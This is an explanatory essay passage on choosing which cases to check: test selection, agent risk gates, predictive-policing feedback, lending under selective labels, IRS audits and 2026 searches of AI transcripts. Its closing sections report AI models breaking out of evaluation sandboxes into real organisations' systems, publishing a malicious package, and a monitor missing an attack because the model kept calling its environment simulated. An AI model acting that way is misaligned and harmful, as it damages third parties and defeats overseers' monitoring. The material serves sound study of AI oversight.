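The paper's summary gives the 95%, but the company usually runs at most 50 tests per change, which is the smaller selection. The same model reaches 95% recall when it can run more tests, so most of the misses at 0.8% come from the selection policy, not the ranking. The company accepts these misses in exchange for faster feedback and runs the full set of tests every night to catch what the selector missed.

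Another part of the policy is a filter that removes tests outside the modified parts of the app and their closest dependencies. Preparing each additional part takes time, and the company has a limited number of emulators. Plyusnin and colleagues acknowledge that the filter may exclude tests that could fail. The filter comes after the ranking, so it can remove a test with a high score, and improving the model wouldn't prevent that.

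The recall figures need some caution. An older system at the company, which chose tests from records of the code they exercise, ran 43% of tests but had a recall of only 21%. Picking 43% of tests at random would have done better. This is possibly because the nightly run tests a whole day's changes together, so the recall of each change's selection may be calculated against all of that night's failures, including those caused by other changes.

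Jungwirth and colleagues found how much this kind of mix-up can matter. They tried to predict relevant tests without any record of past failures. Their model learns which tests developers tend to edit along with which code, on the theory that those tests are relevant when the code changes again. They compared it with a model trained on past failures, using three large projects: BMW's driving software, the code-quality tool Teamscale, and the software development platform GitLab.

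Each ranking's score measures how early the failing tests appear in it. A random order scores about 0.5 and a perfect one close to 1. The new model scored between 0.86 and 0.91, and the model trained on failures scored between 0.93 and 0.98. But 39% of failing tests had no earlier recorded failure, which limits what a model can learn from failures alone. Where the new model did better, this share was 66%.

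Jungwirth and colleagues then examined the 33 changes for which their model had ranked failing tests worse than chance. In 25 of them, all at GitLab, the failure was already present in the main code. In three more, at Teamscale, an earlier change had caused it. So in 28 of the 33 cases, the model had ranked tests for a change that hadn't caused the failure. A team that treated all 33 as forecasting errors would have tried to fix the model's forecasts for failures that those changes hadn't caused.

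Only a few of the other five point to a weakness in the projection. At BMW, two failing tests covered a large part of the code and had hardly ever been edited, so the model had nothing to link them to. BMW's acceptance tests, which check whether the software meets safety and other requirements, have a similar problem because developers rarely edit them. When Jungwirth and colleagues included these tests, the model trained on failures did significantly better than the new model. Reporting results separately for each type of test would reveal such a gap, which a single recall figure could hide.

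The sum-of-scores test wouldn't work for either model without adjustment. The new model estimates whether developers will edit a test, not whether it will fail. Both models also train on equal numbers of positive and negative examples, although failures are rare in practice, so their raw scores are much too high to use as probabilities. Engineers can still compare the models' rankings by their recall for a given number of tests.

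### Updates to machine-learning modules

Dependency graphs are less useful when the change is a retrained machine-learning model. A graph can show which systems use the model, but not whether its behaviour has changed in a way that affects them. *Regression Test Selection for Updated Capability Modules in Compositional ML Systems* treats the safety of a selector as something to measure, because code analysis cannot guarantee it.

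The main experiment used two simulated robot arms that had to put a peg in a hole. Four modules controlled the robot in turn, one for each phase of the task, and the researchers trained four versions of each module. Replacing one version of a module with another gave 48 possible updates. An update counted as a fault unless it raised the success rate of the whole system over 100 attempts.

Fully testing every update takes a lot of work, so the researchers also tried a forecast that needs less testing. They let each module control the robot alone for the whole task and recorded how often it succeeded. Each of the 16 modules needs only one such test, however many updates involve it. An update passes if the new module's solo success rate is no more than five percentage points below the old one's.

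| How the selector decides | Agreement with the correct decision | Cost compared with full testing |
|---|---|---|
| Solo results only | 75% | Close to zero per update |
| Full test of every update | 75% | 100% |
| Solo results if they differ by at least 10 points, otherwise a full test | 81% | 50% |

Full testing agreed with the correct decision for only 36 of the 48 updates because its acceptance rule allows a drop of up to five points, while any drop counts as a fault. For example, when one update to the reaching module lowered the system's success rate from 16% to 13%, full testing measured the drop and accepted the update anyway. The policy caused this error, since the test had measured the outcome directly. The combined method got only three more decisions right than full testing, on one simulated task, so it is less certain that it improves accuracy than that it reduces testing.

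The experiment also contains an example of errors that cancel out. One version of the reaching module was far better than the others, with a solo success rate of 88%. Installing that version raised the system's success rate by as much as 55 points, and replacing it lowered the rate by as much as 59. Averaged over all updates to the module, there was no detectable effect. A forecast of no effect would have matched this average but been badly wrong about individual updates.

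### Changes to AI agents

In the examples so far, deciding not to check a case doesn't change whether it has a fault. A code change breaks the same tests whether or not anyone runs them. But with AI agents, which carry out tasks through actions such as running commands, the rule for choosing what to check can affect what happens next.

In *AGENT-RISK*, Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2026) study what an organisation can learn from its existing logs before changing such an agent. In their main example, a second model, called a monitor, scores the risk of each action, and a gate uses the score to decide whether to allow it. The monitor's scores correspond to the projection and the gate to the policy, although the gate blocks risky actions instead of sending them for a check.

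The method replays each logged episode under the proposed gate until the new gate would act differently from the old one. If that never happens, the outcome is already in the log. If the new gate would end the episode, the organisation has to specify how to count the result, for example as a failed task with no further harm. If the agent would carry on after the gate intervenes, the log has no record of what it would do next.

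Suppose a logged episode has four actions with risk scores of 0.10, 0.20, 0.97 and 0.30, and the new gate stops the agent at any score above 0.94. The gate would stop the episode at the third action, which prevents the harm if it occurred at the fourth action but not if it occurred at the second. If the log records only that the episode was harmful, we can't tell which happened. In a test with 300 episodes, Zhao and colleagues could put an upper bound of 6.4% on harm under a stopping gate when the log recorded the timing of the harm, but only 15.9% when it didn't.

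A retry gate is harder to evaluate because it refuses a risky action and lets the agent try something else. Zhao and colleagues tested two such gates on an agent that ran commands in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, and defined harm as breaking a set policy. They had logged 7,200 episodes in which no gate blocked anything, saving the state of the sandbox before each high-scoring action, so they could go back to the point where a gate would have refused an action and run only the rest of the episode.

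| | Gate 1 | Gate 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Episodes in which the gate blocks an action | 14% | 41% |
| Harm rates compatible with the log alone | 24.4% to 34.5% | 10.0% to 45.1% |
| Harm rate after rerunning the blocked episodes | 27.9% | 15.8% |
| Harm rate in a live test | 28.8% | 16.5% |

The researchers had decided in advance to approve a gate only if they could show that harm was at most 25% and that the agent completed at least 37% of its tasks. They couldn't make either decision from the log alone. The reruns led them to reject gate 1 and approve gate 2, and the live test led to the same decisions. Once they had the log, the reruns took about half as many calls to the agent as the smallest live test that would reliably lead to both decisions.

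For gate 1, treating every refusal as the end of the episode gives a harm rate of 24.5%, which wrongly puts it just under the limit. The live rate was higher because the agent sometimes caused harm after a refusal. The error comes from a wrong assumption about how the agent responds to the gate, not from the monitor's scores or the choice of threshold. An organisation that changes a gate therefore has to forecast the agent's response as well as the risk of each action.

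The reruns are reliable only if a restored episode continues as a live one would. An error in the restored harm rate affects only the blocked episodes, so a two-point error would change the overall figure for gate 2 by at most 0.8 points (41% of 2). The reruns slightly underestimated live harm in all four of Zhao and colleagues' comparisons, including one with an agent that handled airline bookings.

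Other changes make old logs much less useful. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the model behind the agent, the new model reproduced none of 99 logged episodes, although the old model reproduced all of them under the same conditions. The log therefore couldn't be used to determine the new model's harm rate. Telling the agent about the gate also made it abandon more tasks than predicted from the logs.

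The starting workspace also affected the measured harm rate. In another experiment, a second agent took over a workspace from a first one and had a harm rate of 11.5%. Tests of the second agent that started from the saved workspace gave about 11.8%, but tests in a clean workspace gave 17.8%. Auditing an agent in a fresh environment could therefore make a good forecast look wrong or a bad one look right.

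All of these experiments used 14-billion- and 27-billion-parameter models from one open-weight family, and the agents weren't trying to evade the monitor. An agent that recognised the gate and worked around it could behave differently in a rerun than in live use, a problem Zhao and colleagues leave open.

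## Selectors that learn from their own findings, and the cost of random checks

Many teams retrain their selector on the faults it has found. If they treat those findings as representative of all cases, an error in the selector can persist or grow over successive rounds. The standard example is predictive policing, in which software sends patrols to places where police have already recorded incidents. The patrols then record more incidents there.

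### One officer and two districts

Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, represent this loop with an urn of coloured balls. One officer covers two districts, A and B. The urn holds a red ball for each recorded incident in A and a black ball for each in B. Every day, the officer draws a ball at random, puts it back and patrols the matching district. If she comes across a crime, she adds another ball of the same colour.

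The model's assumptions favor the software, because the officer finds crime at its true rate wherever she goes. The only distortion is that she records nothing in the district she didn't visit.

That is enough to mislead her even if the two districts have the same crime rate. The share of red balls settles at a random value that depends on the starting balls and on luck in the early draws. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every long-run split is equally likely, so she could easily end up spending 90% of her time in one of two identical districts.

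Now suppose a patrol comes across a crime 10% of the time in A and 11% in B. The table shows the average results if the police start with 100 recorded incidents in each district and send out 1,000 patrols per round, divided in proportion to recorded incidents. In round 1, 500 patrols in A record 50 incidents and 500 in B record 55. If the police keep all their records, the totals are then 150 and 155, and A gets 492 of the next 1,000 patrols. If they use only the latest round, the counts are 50 and 55, and A gets 476.

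| Round | Patrols in A, using all records | Patrols in A, using only the last round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500 |
| 2 | 492 | 476 |
| 3 | 486 | 452 |
| 10 | 463 | 298 |
| 50 | 428 | 9 |

Dividing patrols in proportion to crime would give A 476 of them in every round. But A's share of new incidents is always a little smaller than its share of patrols, so its share of the records keeps falling. Ensign and colleagues prove that this share eventually falls to zero if the police keep all records.

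That result describes the very long run, since with these crime rates A would take more than 200,000 rounds to drop below 250 patrols. The loop is much faster when old records expire, as the last column shows. Ensign and colleagues have no proof for an urn that discards old records, but they simulated one and found the same tendency.

Whether this is a failure depends on what the police want. If they want to find as many crimes as possible, sending every patrol to B is correct in this model, since 1,000 patrols would find 110 crimes there and only about 105 if they were divided in proportion to crime. Ensign and colleagues assume that the police want the proportional split. The records also misrepresent where crime happens, because they end up showing nearly all of it in B, which has only 52%.

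### Reports from residents

Police also record crimes that residents report, and these don't depend on where patrols went. Ensign and colleagues add such reports to the urn, giving them a weight w and the patrols' own discoveries a weight 1 − w. They assume that residents report crime at its true rate. If the crime rates are a in district A and b in district B, with b the higher, A's long-run share of patrols x is the smaller solution of

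(1 − w)(b − a)x² − [(1 − w)(b − a) + w(a + b)]x + wa = 0

| Crime rate in A | Crime rate in B | Weight on reports | A's share of crime | A's long-run share of patrols |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | 0% | 48% | 0% |
| 10% | 11% | 5% | 48% | 29% |
| 10% | 11% | 50% | 48% | 46% |
| 10% | 30% | 50% | 25% | 18% |

Even a small weight on reports keeps A from losing all its patrols, but its share stays too low unless the police ignore their own discoveries. If reports and discoveries get equal weight, the error is minor when the districts have similar amounts of crime, but A gets almost 30% fewer patrols than it should when B has three times as much. Ensign and colleagues point out that large differences between districts are also the reason to use a forecast.

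People report crime at different rates depending on the area and the type of crime, so crime reports can add an error of their own.

### Correcting the records

Ensign and colleagues' correction changes what the officer records. When she discovers a crime, she draws a second ball and adds a ball for the crime only if the second ball is the other colour. Suppose 90% of the balls are red, the colour for A. She then patrols A on 90% of days but discards 90% of the crimes she finds there, while she patrols B on 10% of days and discards 10%. The chance that she patrols a district and records a crime she finds there is 9% for both (90% × 10% and 10% × 90%), so new records arrive in proportion to the true crime rates. The filter doesn't apply to crimes that residents report.

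With a 90:10 split and equal crime rates, the filter discards 82% of the officer's discoveries. She could instead keep them all and weight each by the inverse of her chance of visiting that district, as in a random audit with unequal chances. Either way, she has to keep visiting both districts, because no weight can correct for a district she never visits.

### The evidence from Oakland

Ensign and colleagues tested the model with data on drug crime in Oakland, California, which Lum and Isaac had assembled for a 2016 study. Police records showed 609 incidents in the area with the most and 7 in a randomly chosen area, a ratio of 87 to 1. But drug use estimated from public-health surveys was 3.69 incidents a day in the first area and 2.36 in the second, a ratio of only 1.6 to 1.

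The researchers filled the urn according to the police records and then simulated patrols that found drug use at the estimated rates. When they updated the urn using only the patrols' discoveries, every patrol eventually went to the first area. With the correction, that area's share of patrols settled near the proportional 61%.

They also simulated a year of PredPol, a commercial program that assumes one incident makes others nearby more likely. Its division of patrols varied widely between simulations and did not settle at the right shares, even when the data included residents' reports. When the researchers filtered its input in the same way, without changing the program itself, the results varied around the right shares.

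The gap between police records and survey estimates in Oakland is real to the extent that the surveys are accurate. But the feedback is simulated, so it doesn't show how fast a real police force's records would drift. The speed would depend on how closely commanders follow the software, how long the software keeps old records, and how much of its data comes from patrols.

### Loans that change the applicants

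The crime rates in the urn model never change, but a prediction can change the population it describes, which researchers call performative prediction. For example, applicants may rearrange their finances to score better on a credit model, and getting a loan may raise or lower their credit score. In 2020, Perdomo and colleagues showed that a lender who keeps retraining can reach a stable model, meaning one that best fits the population that results from using it. Their proof assumes that the population doesn't react too strongly and that the lender learns every applicant's outcome.

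*Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) removes the second requirement. Its lender sees every applicant's record but learns repayment outcomes only for applicants whose scores reach a threshold. As with bail, outcomes are known only for the cases that looked safe.

Valdrighi and colleagues show that retraining on accepted applicants alone can fail completely, even if applicants don't react to the model at all. In their example, 90% of applicants are of type −1, 10% are of type +1, and all of them would repay. The model scores each applicant by multiplying their type by a number θ, which can't be negative, and the lender accepts anyone who scores at least zero.

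If the lender knew every outcome, it would set θ to zero and accept everyone, because a positive θ wrongly predicts default for 90% of applicants. But if it starts with a positive θ, it accepts only type +1 applicants. They all repay, so retraining raises θ to its maximum. The lender keeps refusing the other 90%, and its records contain no sign of a mistake. The example relies on a model too simple to predict that both types will repay, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen.

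Valdrighi and colleagues instead give each refused applicant a range of possible repayment probabilities and train the model for the worst case within that range. They derive the range from similar applicants whom the lender accepted. Suppose an accepted applicant has a 60% chance of repaying, and the probability can change by at most 15 percentage points per unit of difference between applicants. A refused applicant one unit away must then have a chance between 45% and 75%.

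The researchers don't prove that this method settles on one model. They prove that its long-run distance from the stable model is at most

κ / (1 − η)

Here κ is the largest error that the missing outcomes can cause in one retraining, and η measures how strongly one model affects the next through the population's reaction. The limit on κ is lower when the lender refuses fewer people or can give them narrower ranges. Feedback multiplies the error, so the maximum distance is 2κ if η is 0.5 and 10κ if η is 0.9.

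They tested the method on simulated lending based on real credit-score data, with 100,000 applicants in each of 400 rounds. By the end, the average range for refused applicants was 16% to 24%. The resulting model was closer to the stable one than any competing method's, including that of training on accepted applicants alone. Training on accepted applicants from the last three rounds did about as badly as training on those from the latest round alone.

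However, the lender has to know how quickly repayment probabilities can change between similar applicants, and it can't learn this about applicants below the threshold from those it accepted above it. One way to find out is to accept some applicants at random. In the simulation, the true figure was 0.15 per unit, and the researchers' cautious estimate was 0.287 with 2,000 random acceptances and 0.207 with 10,000. Using 0.287 instead of the true figure increased the model's distance from the stable one from 0.212 to 0.363, but raised its prediction loss of 0.336 by only 0.001. A rough estimate may therefore be good enough, at least in this simulation.

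A lender that looks only at accepted applicants can also overlook unfairness. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 people who would repay, and the lender accepts 800 from one group and 300 from the other. Among accepted applicants, the acceptance rate is 100% in both groups, so the lender sees no disparity. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) prove in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* that this happens however large the true difference is. Filling in the missing outcomes with predictions doesn't necessarily help, because a policy can come to look fair by exploiting their errors.

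### When an unpromising check is worth making

Random checks use budget that could have gone to directed ones. Suppose the team with 1,000 checks takes the 100 lowest-scoring cases off its list and checks 100 randomly chosen cases instead. If the directed checks would have found 5 faults and the random ones find 1, the team finds 4 fewer faults in exchange for learning about the cases it normally skips. Computer scientists call this a trade-off between exploitation (using what the team already believes) and exploration (testing those beliefs).

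Exploration can pay for itself. Suppose a check costs $150, finding a fault is worth $1,000, and an agency has never inspected a certain type of business. The agency thinks there is a one-in-three chance that 30% of these businesses have a fault and a two-in-three chance that none do. The expected fault rate is therefore 10%, so a single check loses $50 on average.

But if there are 100 such businesses, the agency can check 10 and continue with the other 90 only if it finds a fault. If the rate is 30%, the agency finds at least one fault in the first 10 checks 97% of the time and gains about $14,600 on average. If the rate is zero, it loses $1,500. Overall, the plan gains about $3,900. If there were only 10 businesses, checking them all would lose $500 on average, because the agency would have none left on which to use what it learned.

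Wei (2021), in *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels*, works out the best policy for a similar problem. Applicants who look identical arrive one after another, and the lender learns an outcome only if it lends. A repaid loan earns 1 − c, a default costs c, and a refusal earns nothing. A lender that knew the repayment rate would lend whenever the rate was above c. Otherwise, if p is its current estimate after n loans, the value of its position is

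V(n, p) = max{0, p − c + γ[p × V(after a repayment) + (1 − p) × V(after a default)]}

The discount factor γ, slightly below 1, makes future earnings count less than present ones. The term p − c is the expected profit on the next loan, and the part in brackets is the value of continuing with what that loan reveals. Because that value can't be negative, the lender should sometimes accept an expected loss on the next loan. Wei proves that the best policy is a threshold on p that starts below c and rises towards it as outcomes accumulate. The lender starts out lenient and becomes stricter because each new outcome adds less to what it already knows.

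If the estimate falls below the threshold, the lender stops lending and gets no further data that could correct the estimate. In the inspection example, even when 30% of the businesses have a fault, there is about a 3% chance that the first 10 checks find none, and the agency then never returns. Stopping for good is optimal only because Wei assumes that the repayment rate never changes. A real agency would need to check again from time to time, since businesses change owners and habits.

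*Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (Wei, 2020), an earlier version of the work, also considers a lender that maximizes average profit over an unlimited future, without discounting. The best policies for this lender always keep some chance of accepting, however bad the record looks, because the cost of any one loan is negligible in an infinite average.

When applicants differ, Wei's 2021 paper uses a separate threshold for each type and reports higher earnings than competing methods on lending and criminal-justice data. But the policy explores only as far as exploring increases earnings, so it can stop lending to a type of applicant without a precise estimate of how many would have repaid. An agency that needs to know its recall may have to pay for random checks that cost more than they bring in.

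### Combining the two kinds of tax audit

The IRS spends money on research audits to get this information. Henderson and colleagues estimated what the agency might save by combining these audits with the ones meant to collect tax. They treated the returns in research audits from 2006 to 2014 as the whole population and simulated choosing 600 returns a year from more than 10,000. They retrained the model on each year's audit results after a one-year delay. Each method had to find unpaid tax and estimate the average amount that auditing everyone would recover.

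| How the 600 audits are chosen | Unpaid tax found | Bias of the estimate | Standard deviation of the estimate | Audits that find less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest predictions only | $43.6m | 16.4% | 8.8% | 36.5% |
| 90% highest predictions, 10% random | $41.3m | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38.3% |
| Adaptive bins, higher revenue | $41.5m | 0.4% | 31.0% | 37.6% |
| Adaptive bins, steadier estimate | $40.5m | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38.3% |
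| All random | $12.7m | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53.1% |

Choosing every return at random would have lost more than two thirds of the revenue. Using 10% of the audits for random checks lost only about 5%, a difference within the margin of error, and reduced the bias by more than half. In the mixed and directed rows, a model estimated the total from all the audits so far. An estimate from only the random 10% had no bias in theory, but its standard deviation was 37.4%.

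Henderson and colleagues' own method, adaptive bin sampling, groups returns by predicted unpaid tax and draws more heavily from the groups with higher predictions, while giving every return a known chance of selection. The same inverse weights then give an unbiased estimate from the audits that bring in the revenue. The IRS could also set a minimum chance for every group, which would make the estimate steadier but lower revenue.

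In this test, the unbiased estimates were often further from the truth than the biased ones. The typical error, combining bias and standard deviation, was about 10% for the model with 10% random audits and about 25% for the steadier version of adaptive bins. Henderson and colleagues still prefer adaptive bins because public agencies often need an estimate that is provably unbiased. The comparison also depends on sample size, because with 15,000 audits instead of 600, random variation would shrink to about a fifth, but a model's bias might not shrink at all.

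The test probably overstates how well the purely directed method works. Its model made enough errors to send many audits to ordinary returns, so some exploration happened by accident, and there might be less of it in a larger population. Henderson and colleagues also left out how taxpayers would react to a new way of choosing audits.

Random selection doesn't remove errors in the audits themselves. According to *Tax Gap* (2024), a report by GAO, the US Congress's audit office, the IRS estimated that individuals' underreporting made up $278 billion of the $496 billion annual tax gap for 2014 to 2016. The estimate from the random audits alone was $145 billion. The rest was a statistical adjustment for underreporting that examiners missed, and the IRS had not analysed why they missed so much.

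The IRS was also testing an AI method for choosing the research sample, and GAO found that it hadn't finished documenting the models' key components and technical specifications. These records matter because weighting the results requires knowing each return's chance of selection. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) had also found a flaw in the older procedure. Its *National Research Program Tax Return Selection Process* (2022) reports that the IRS did not independently choose the seed numbers, which start a random number generator, before drawing subsamples.

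### Who bears the cost of a random check

A random audit can put an honest taxpayer through weeks of questions to improve a statistical estimate. In Henderson and colleagues' data, 53% of random audits found less than $200. They note that people may see such audits as unfair and that going through one can reduce later compliance.

But more than a third of the audits with the highest predictions also found less than $200, so ending random audits would not spare every honest taxpayer. Spending 10% of the budget on random audits raised the share of audits that found less than $200 by only about two percentage points. Random selection also spreads the burden across more people, whereas a selector that learns from its own findings may keep returning to the same ones, as the simulated patrols in Oakland kept returning to the same districts.

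The IRS has tried to make random audits less intrusive. Its earlier programme ended amid cost overruns and complaints from taxpayers, according to Laffie's *National Research Program*. GAO's *Tax Administration* reports that the agency's last detailed study before the new programme dated from the late 1980s, so it was relying on outdated information about compliance. In the new programme, which began with returns for 2001, examiners first gathered what the IRS and third parties already knew about a taxpayer, then decided whether an audit was needed. Even so, Laffie reports that examiners accepted only 5.5% of the 46,007 returns as accurate and chose nearly 90% for face-to-face audits.

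The objection is much stronger when a check can injure someone. A hospital can't biopsy randomly chosen patients without their consent the way the IRS audits randomly chosen returns. Patients can agree to a biopsy as part of a trial, but those who volunteer may differ from those who don't. The hospital can also use a safer check, such as a follow-up call, and accept that this check will miss some disease. If doctors exclude patients for whom a biopsy is too dangerous, the resulting estimate doesn't cover those patients. The objection doesn't apply to Facebook's learning runs, which needed only spare machines.

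With loans, a random check means lending to someone the model would reject. If the borrower defaults, the lender loses money and the borrower's credit record suffers.

With bail, only released defendants are checked, so a random audit would have to release some defendants whom judges consider too risky. Those defendants would benefit, but other people could be harmed if the judges were right. Kleinberg and colleagues' comparison of judges needs no random releases, but it can't cover defendants whom even the most lenient judges jail.

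## Searching AI transcripts for incidents in 2026

Checking an AI transcript carries little of the risk of doing a biopsy or making a bad loan, because the events are over by the time anyone reads it. The transcript records what a model wrote, the actions it took and the results. But AI developers have far more transcripts than people can read, so they use text scans and other models to choose which ones to check. In 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both released figures from such searches.

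### Three incidents in 141,006 runs

Anthropic tests the hacking ability of its Claude models with capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets a fictional scenario and has to break into another machine to find a hidden piece of information, the flag. On 21 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of a sealed test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for AI models and datasets. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own records for similar cases.

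Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Within a day of starting, Anthropic had found three incidents, involving six runs. Irregular, an outside company, had built the exercises. The prompts told Claude that it had no internet access, but it did, because of a misunderstanding between the two companies.

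In four of the runs, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target. In another, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems installed it. In the last, an unreleased research model lost contact with its target, looked for alternatives online and broke into a third organisation's application.

The earliest of these incidents dated from April, and nobody had noticed any of them. Anthropic concedes that a test environment with only fictional scenarios may appear low-risk because nothing in it is real, but this prediction about impact was wrong. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic adds that its monitoring work had missed evaluations, especially those run in other companies' environments. It watched some high-risk evaluations live, but generally ran automated reviews on only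 a sample of transcripts afterwards.

The six runs were about one in 23,500, so a small random sample would probably have missed them all. A random tenth of the 141,006 runs would have had a 47% chance of including at least one, and a random hundredth a 6% chance. Light sampling is sensible when an environment really is sealed, so the policy's error came mostly from the projection.

The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, asks why anyone should trust Anthropic to notice serious misbehaviour when it went looking only because another company had an accident. The question is fair, because Anthropic's regular monitoring had caught none of the three incidents. However, he writes as if all 141,006 runs had open internet access, when Anthropic had said only that they could have had it.

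### The fourth incident

Anthropic had asked METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, for an independent investigation. In August, Anthropic's staff were assembling transcripts to share with METR when they found a set of runs with internet access that the July search had missed. One run contained a fourth incident, from January. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a misconfiguration prevented it. The model then broke into a third party's machine. Anthropic disclosed the incident on 9 September, according to the Straits Times article *Anthropic reports fourth cybersecurity incident with early version of Claude*.

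In a letter a week earlier, the US congressman Greg Casar had asked Anthropic whether it could now affirm that there had been only three incidents. He also asked which period, models and types of evaluation the 141,006 runs covered, which the number of runs alone doesn't show. Casar (2026) complained that an earlier response from the company had not fully answered either question.

The July search found three of the four incidents now known in Anthropic's evaluations, or six of the seven runs. Its recall was therefore at most 75% by incident and 86% by run.

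It is less clear whether the projection or the search failed. Anthropic explains that it relied on an "agentic search", one carried out by an AI agent, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. It says that this search missed a set of transcripts that "also turned out to have internet access". Two different failures fit that description:

- Anthropic believed that these runs had no internet access. Its projection then gave them no chance of an incident, and a more careful search of the runs it considered risky would not have helped.
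- Anthropic would have considered these runs risky, but the agent didn't retrieve them. The projection was then right and the search was incomplete.

A list of risky environments, written before the search began, would settle whether the search failed. It failed if the missed runs came from an environment on the list.

The details of the fourth incident make the miss harder to excuse in either case. It happened in the same partner's environment as the other three, and the model reached the internet by the same route as in the third. By 24 July, Anthropic knew that this environment had let models reach the internet. From then on, any sensible forecast would have rated every run there as at risk, whatever the company had believed the day before. Anthropic had good reason to warn the affected organisations before it finished checking, but three was only the number of incidents it had found by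 then.

### From 481 million transcripts to 9.2 million

After the fourth incident, Anthropic searched much more widely. It collected about 481 million transcripts, including all those from its Frontier Red Team, many evaluations that had nothing to do with hacking, and records from training. It first scanned them for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts (1.9%) that the scan flagged. This search found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

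The new search depended much less on beliefs about which environments were sealed. It checked the transcripts for evidence of a connection, so it could still find a run in a supposedly sealed environment. But it could have missed incidents at several points.

The first is the collection, which covers "many" evaluations but not all of them. Anthropic can search only the transcripts it has. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests. Anthropic's count of four excludes this case, which the company plans to assess separately.

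The address scan then removed about 472 million transcripts. It could miss an incident if part of the log was missing. Because it searched for internet access, it could also miss a case where a model damaged one of Anthropic's internal systems without that access.

A random audit of the 472 million transcripts would show whether the scan was missing something common, but it couldn't rule out a few rare incidents. Even if 3,000 randomly chosen transcripts contained no incidents, the rate could still be one in 1,000, or about 470,000 transcripts. Network logs could provide a more useful test because they record connections independently of what appears in the transcript. Staff could take runs known to have reached the internet and count how many the address scan had flagged. Casar asked whether anyone had collected such logs for the evaluation environments and who was responsible for reviewing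 them.

Claude's review of the remaining 9.2 million could also have missed incidents. It recognised all four known ones, but a reviewer that catches only 47% of incidents would find four out of four about 5% of the time. The people who designed the search also knew about these four, which all came from one partner's exercises. Finding them again is therefore weak evidence of how well the search would find other kinds of incident.

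Finally, "similar or worse severity" does not rule out less serious cases. Anthropic had already found some in a separate check of its recent internal evaluations. Models had made use of several misconfigured sandboxes but had not compromised any system outside them.

### When the reviewer believes the transcript

Anthropic also tested whether its existing monitors would have caught the first three incidents. One monitor, which checks transcripts after the fact for sabotage and unusually reckless actions, flagged about half of Opus 4.7's actions during the attack but only about 1% of Mythos 5's. Mythos 5 had kept writing that its environment was simulated, and the monitor treated this as true. When the researchers removed the model's reasoning and left only messages, actions and results, the share flagged rose to about 50%. The monitor would also have flagged the research model's run, but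 probably only because that model wrote about the harm it had done.

A different reviewer searched the 9.2 million transcripts, and it did find the Mythos 5 incident. But the example above shows how a monitor's recall can depend on the model it monitors. An incident is easier to find if the model describes it as one than if the model gives a harmless explanation for everything it does. A test on the first kind of incident would overstate recall for the second.

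People can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic called the incidents closer to operational failures than to failures of the models, partly because Claude had kept referring to a simulation. In September, it said it should not have relied solely on what Claude said to make such strong claims about what Claude believed. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that justified carrying on. When researchers showed Mythos 5 the outputs from its run one at a time, without the context, it judged that 79% came from real systems. During the run, it had clearly read the evidence that way only 1% of the time.

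The July post had also described the research model's behaviour as somewhat encouraging, because the model stopped its attack once it identified the target as a real company. When the researchers replayed the run from that point, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. It might still have stopped later, since a small chance at each step can add up over a long run. But the original transcript was a poor guide to what the model would usually do, even though it accurately recorded what happened.

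Other safeguards, the classifiers that block hacking requests in one of Anthropic's released models, would have stopped all three runs. But the instructions alone are enough to trigger these classifiers, because the instructions describe an offensive exercise. Anthropic doesn't use them in hacking evaluations because they flag too much. A monitor that flags every exercise has 100% recall but can't distinguish an incident from an ordinary run.

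Anthropic also says its new live monitors catch these behaviours reliably. It built them after the July incidents to detect this kind of escape, so they still need to be tested on cases other than the ones that led to their creation.

### Contractor conversations without biological filters

Anthropic's other disclosure concerned people who converse with its models and rate their answers, whose work it organises through outside vendors. Anthropic normally runs classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but from May 2025 to April 2026 they did not run on any traffic from its human-feedback platforms. About 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, which takes the figures from Anthropic's Risk Report of 14 August 2026. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026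 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the same 186-page document, also describes an eleven-month gap.

A setting meant for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging, so the platforms sent reviewers no alerts for eleven months. Someone who saw only the alerts could not have told this apart from a period without misuse.

After discovering the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 scan every message people sent during the period and flag harmful biological content. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk.

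| Source of the flagged transcripts | Number | Read by staff, according to The Next Web |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own teams | 757 | None mentioned |
| Deliberate red-teaming | 378 | 30, chosen at random |
| Everyone else | 62 | All 62 |

Red-teaming means trying to provoke harmful answers to test a model, so flags are expected there. Staff found no clearly concerning misuse in the 92 transcripts they read, although a handful of conversations could have had both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic concluded that the gap was very unlikely to have raised real-world risk, partly because most conversations were short. But it also concluded that other, similar problems were now more likely to exist without its knowledge, and it raised its rating of the risk its models had posed in February from "very low" to "low".

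### Why a harmless gap can raise the estimated risk

These conclusions are compatible because the first is about misuse in the conversations that took place and the second is about missing safeguards elsewhere. In its February report, Anthropic had not considered the human-feedback platforms as a place where harm could occur, which in effect gave them a risk score of zero. The discovery proved that the company's list of such places was incomplete, regardless of what people had typed on the platforms.

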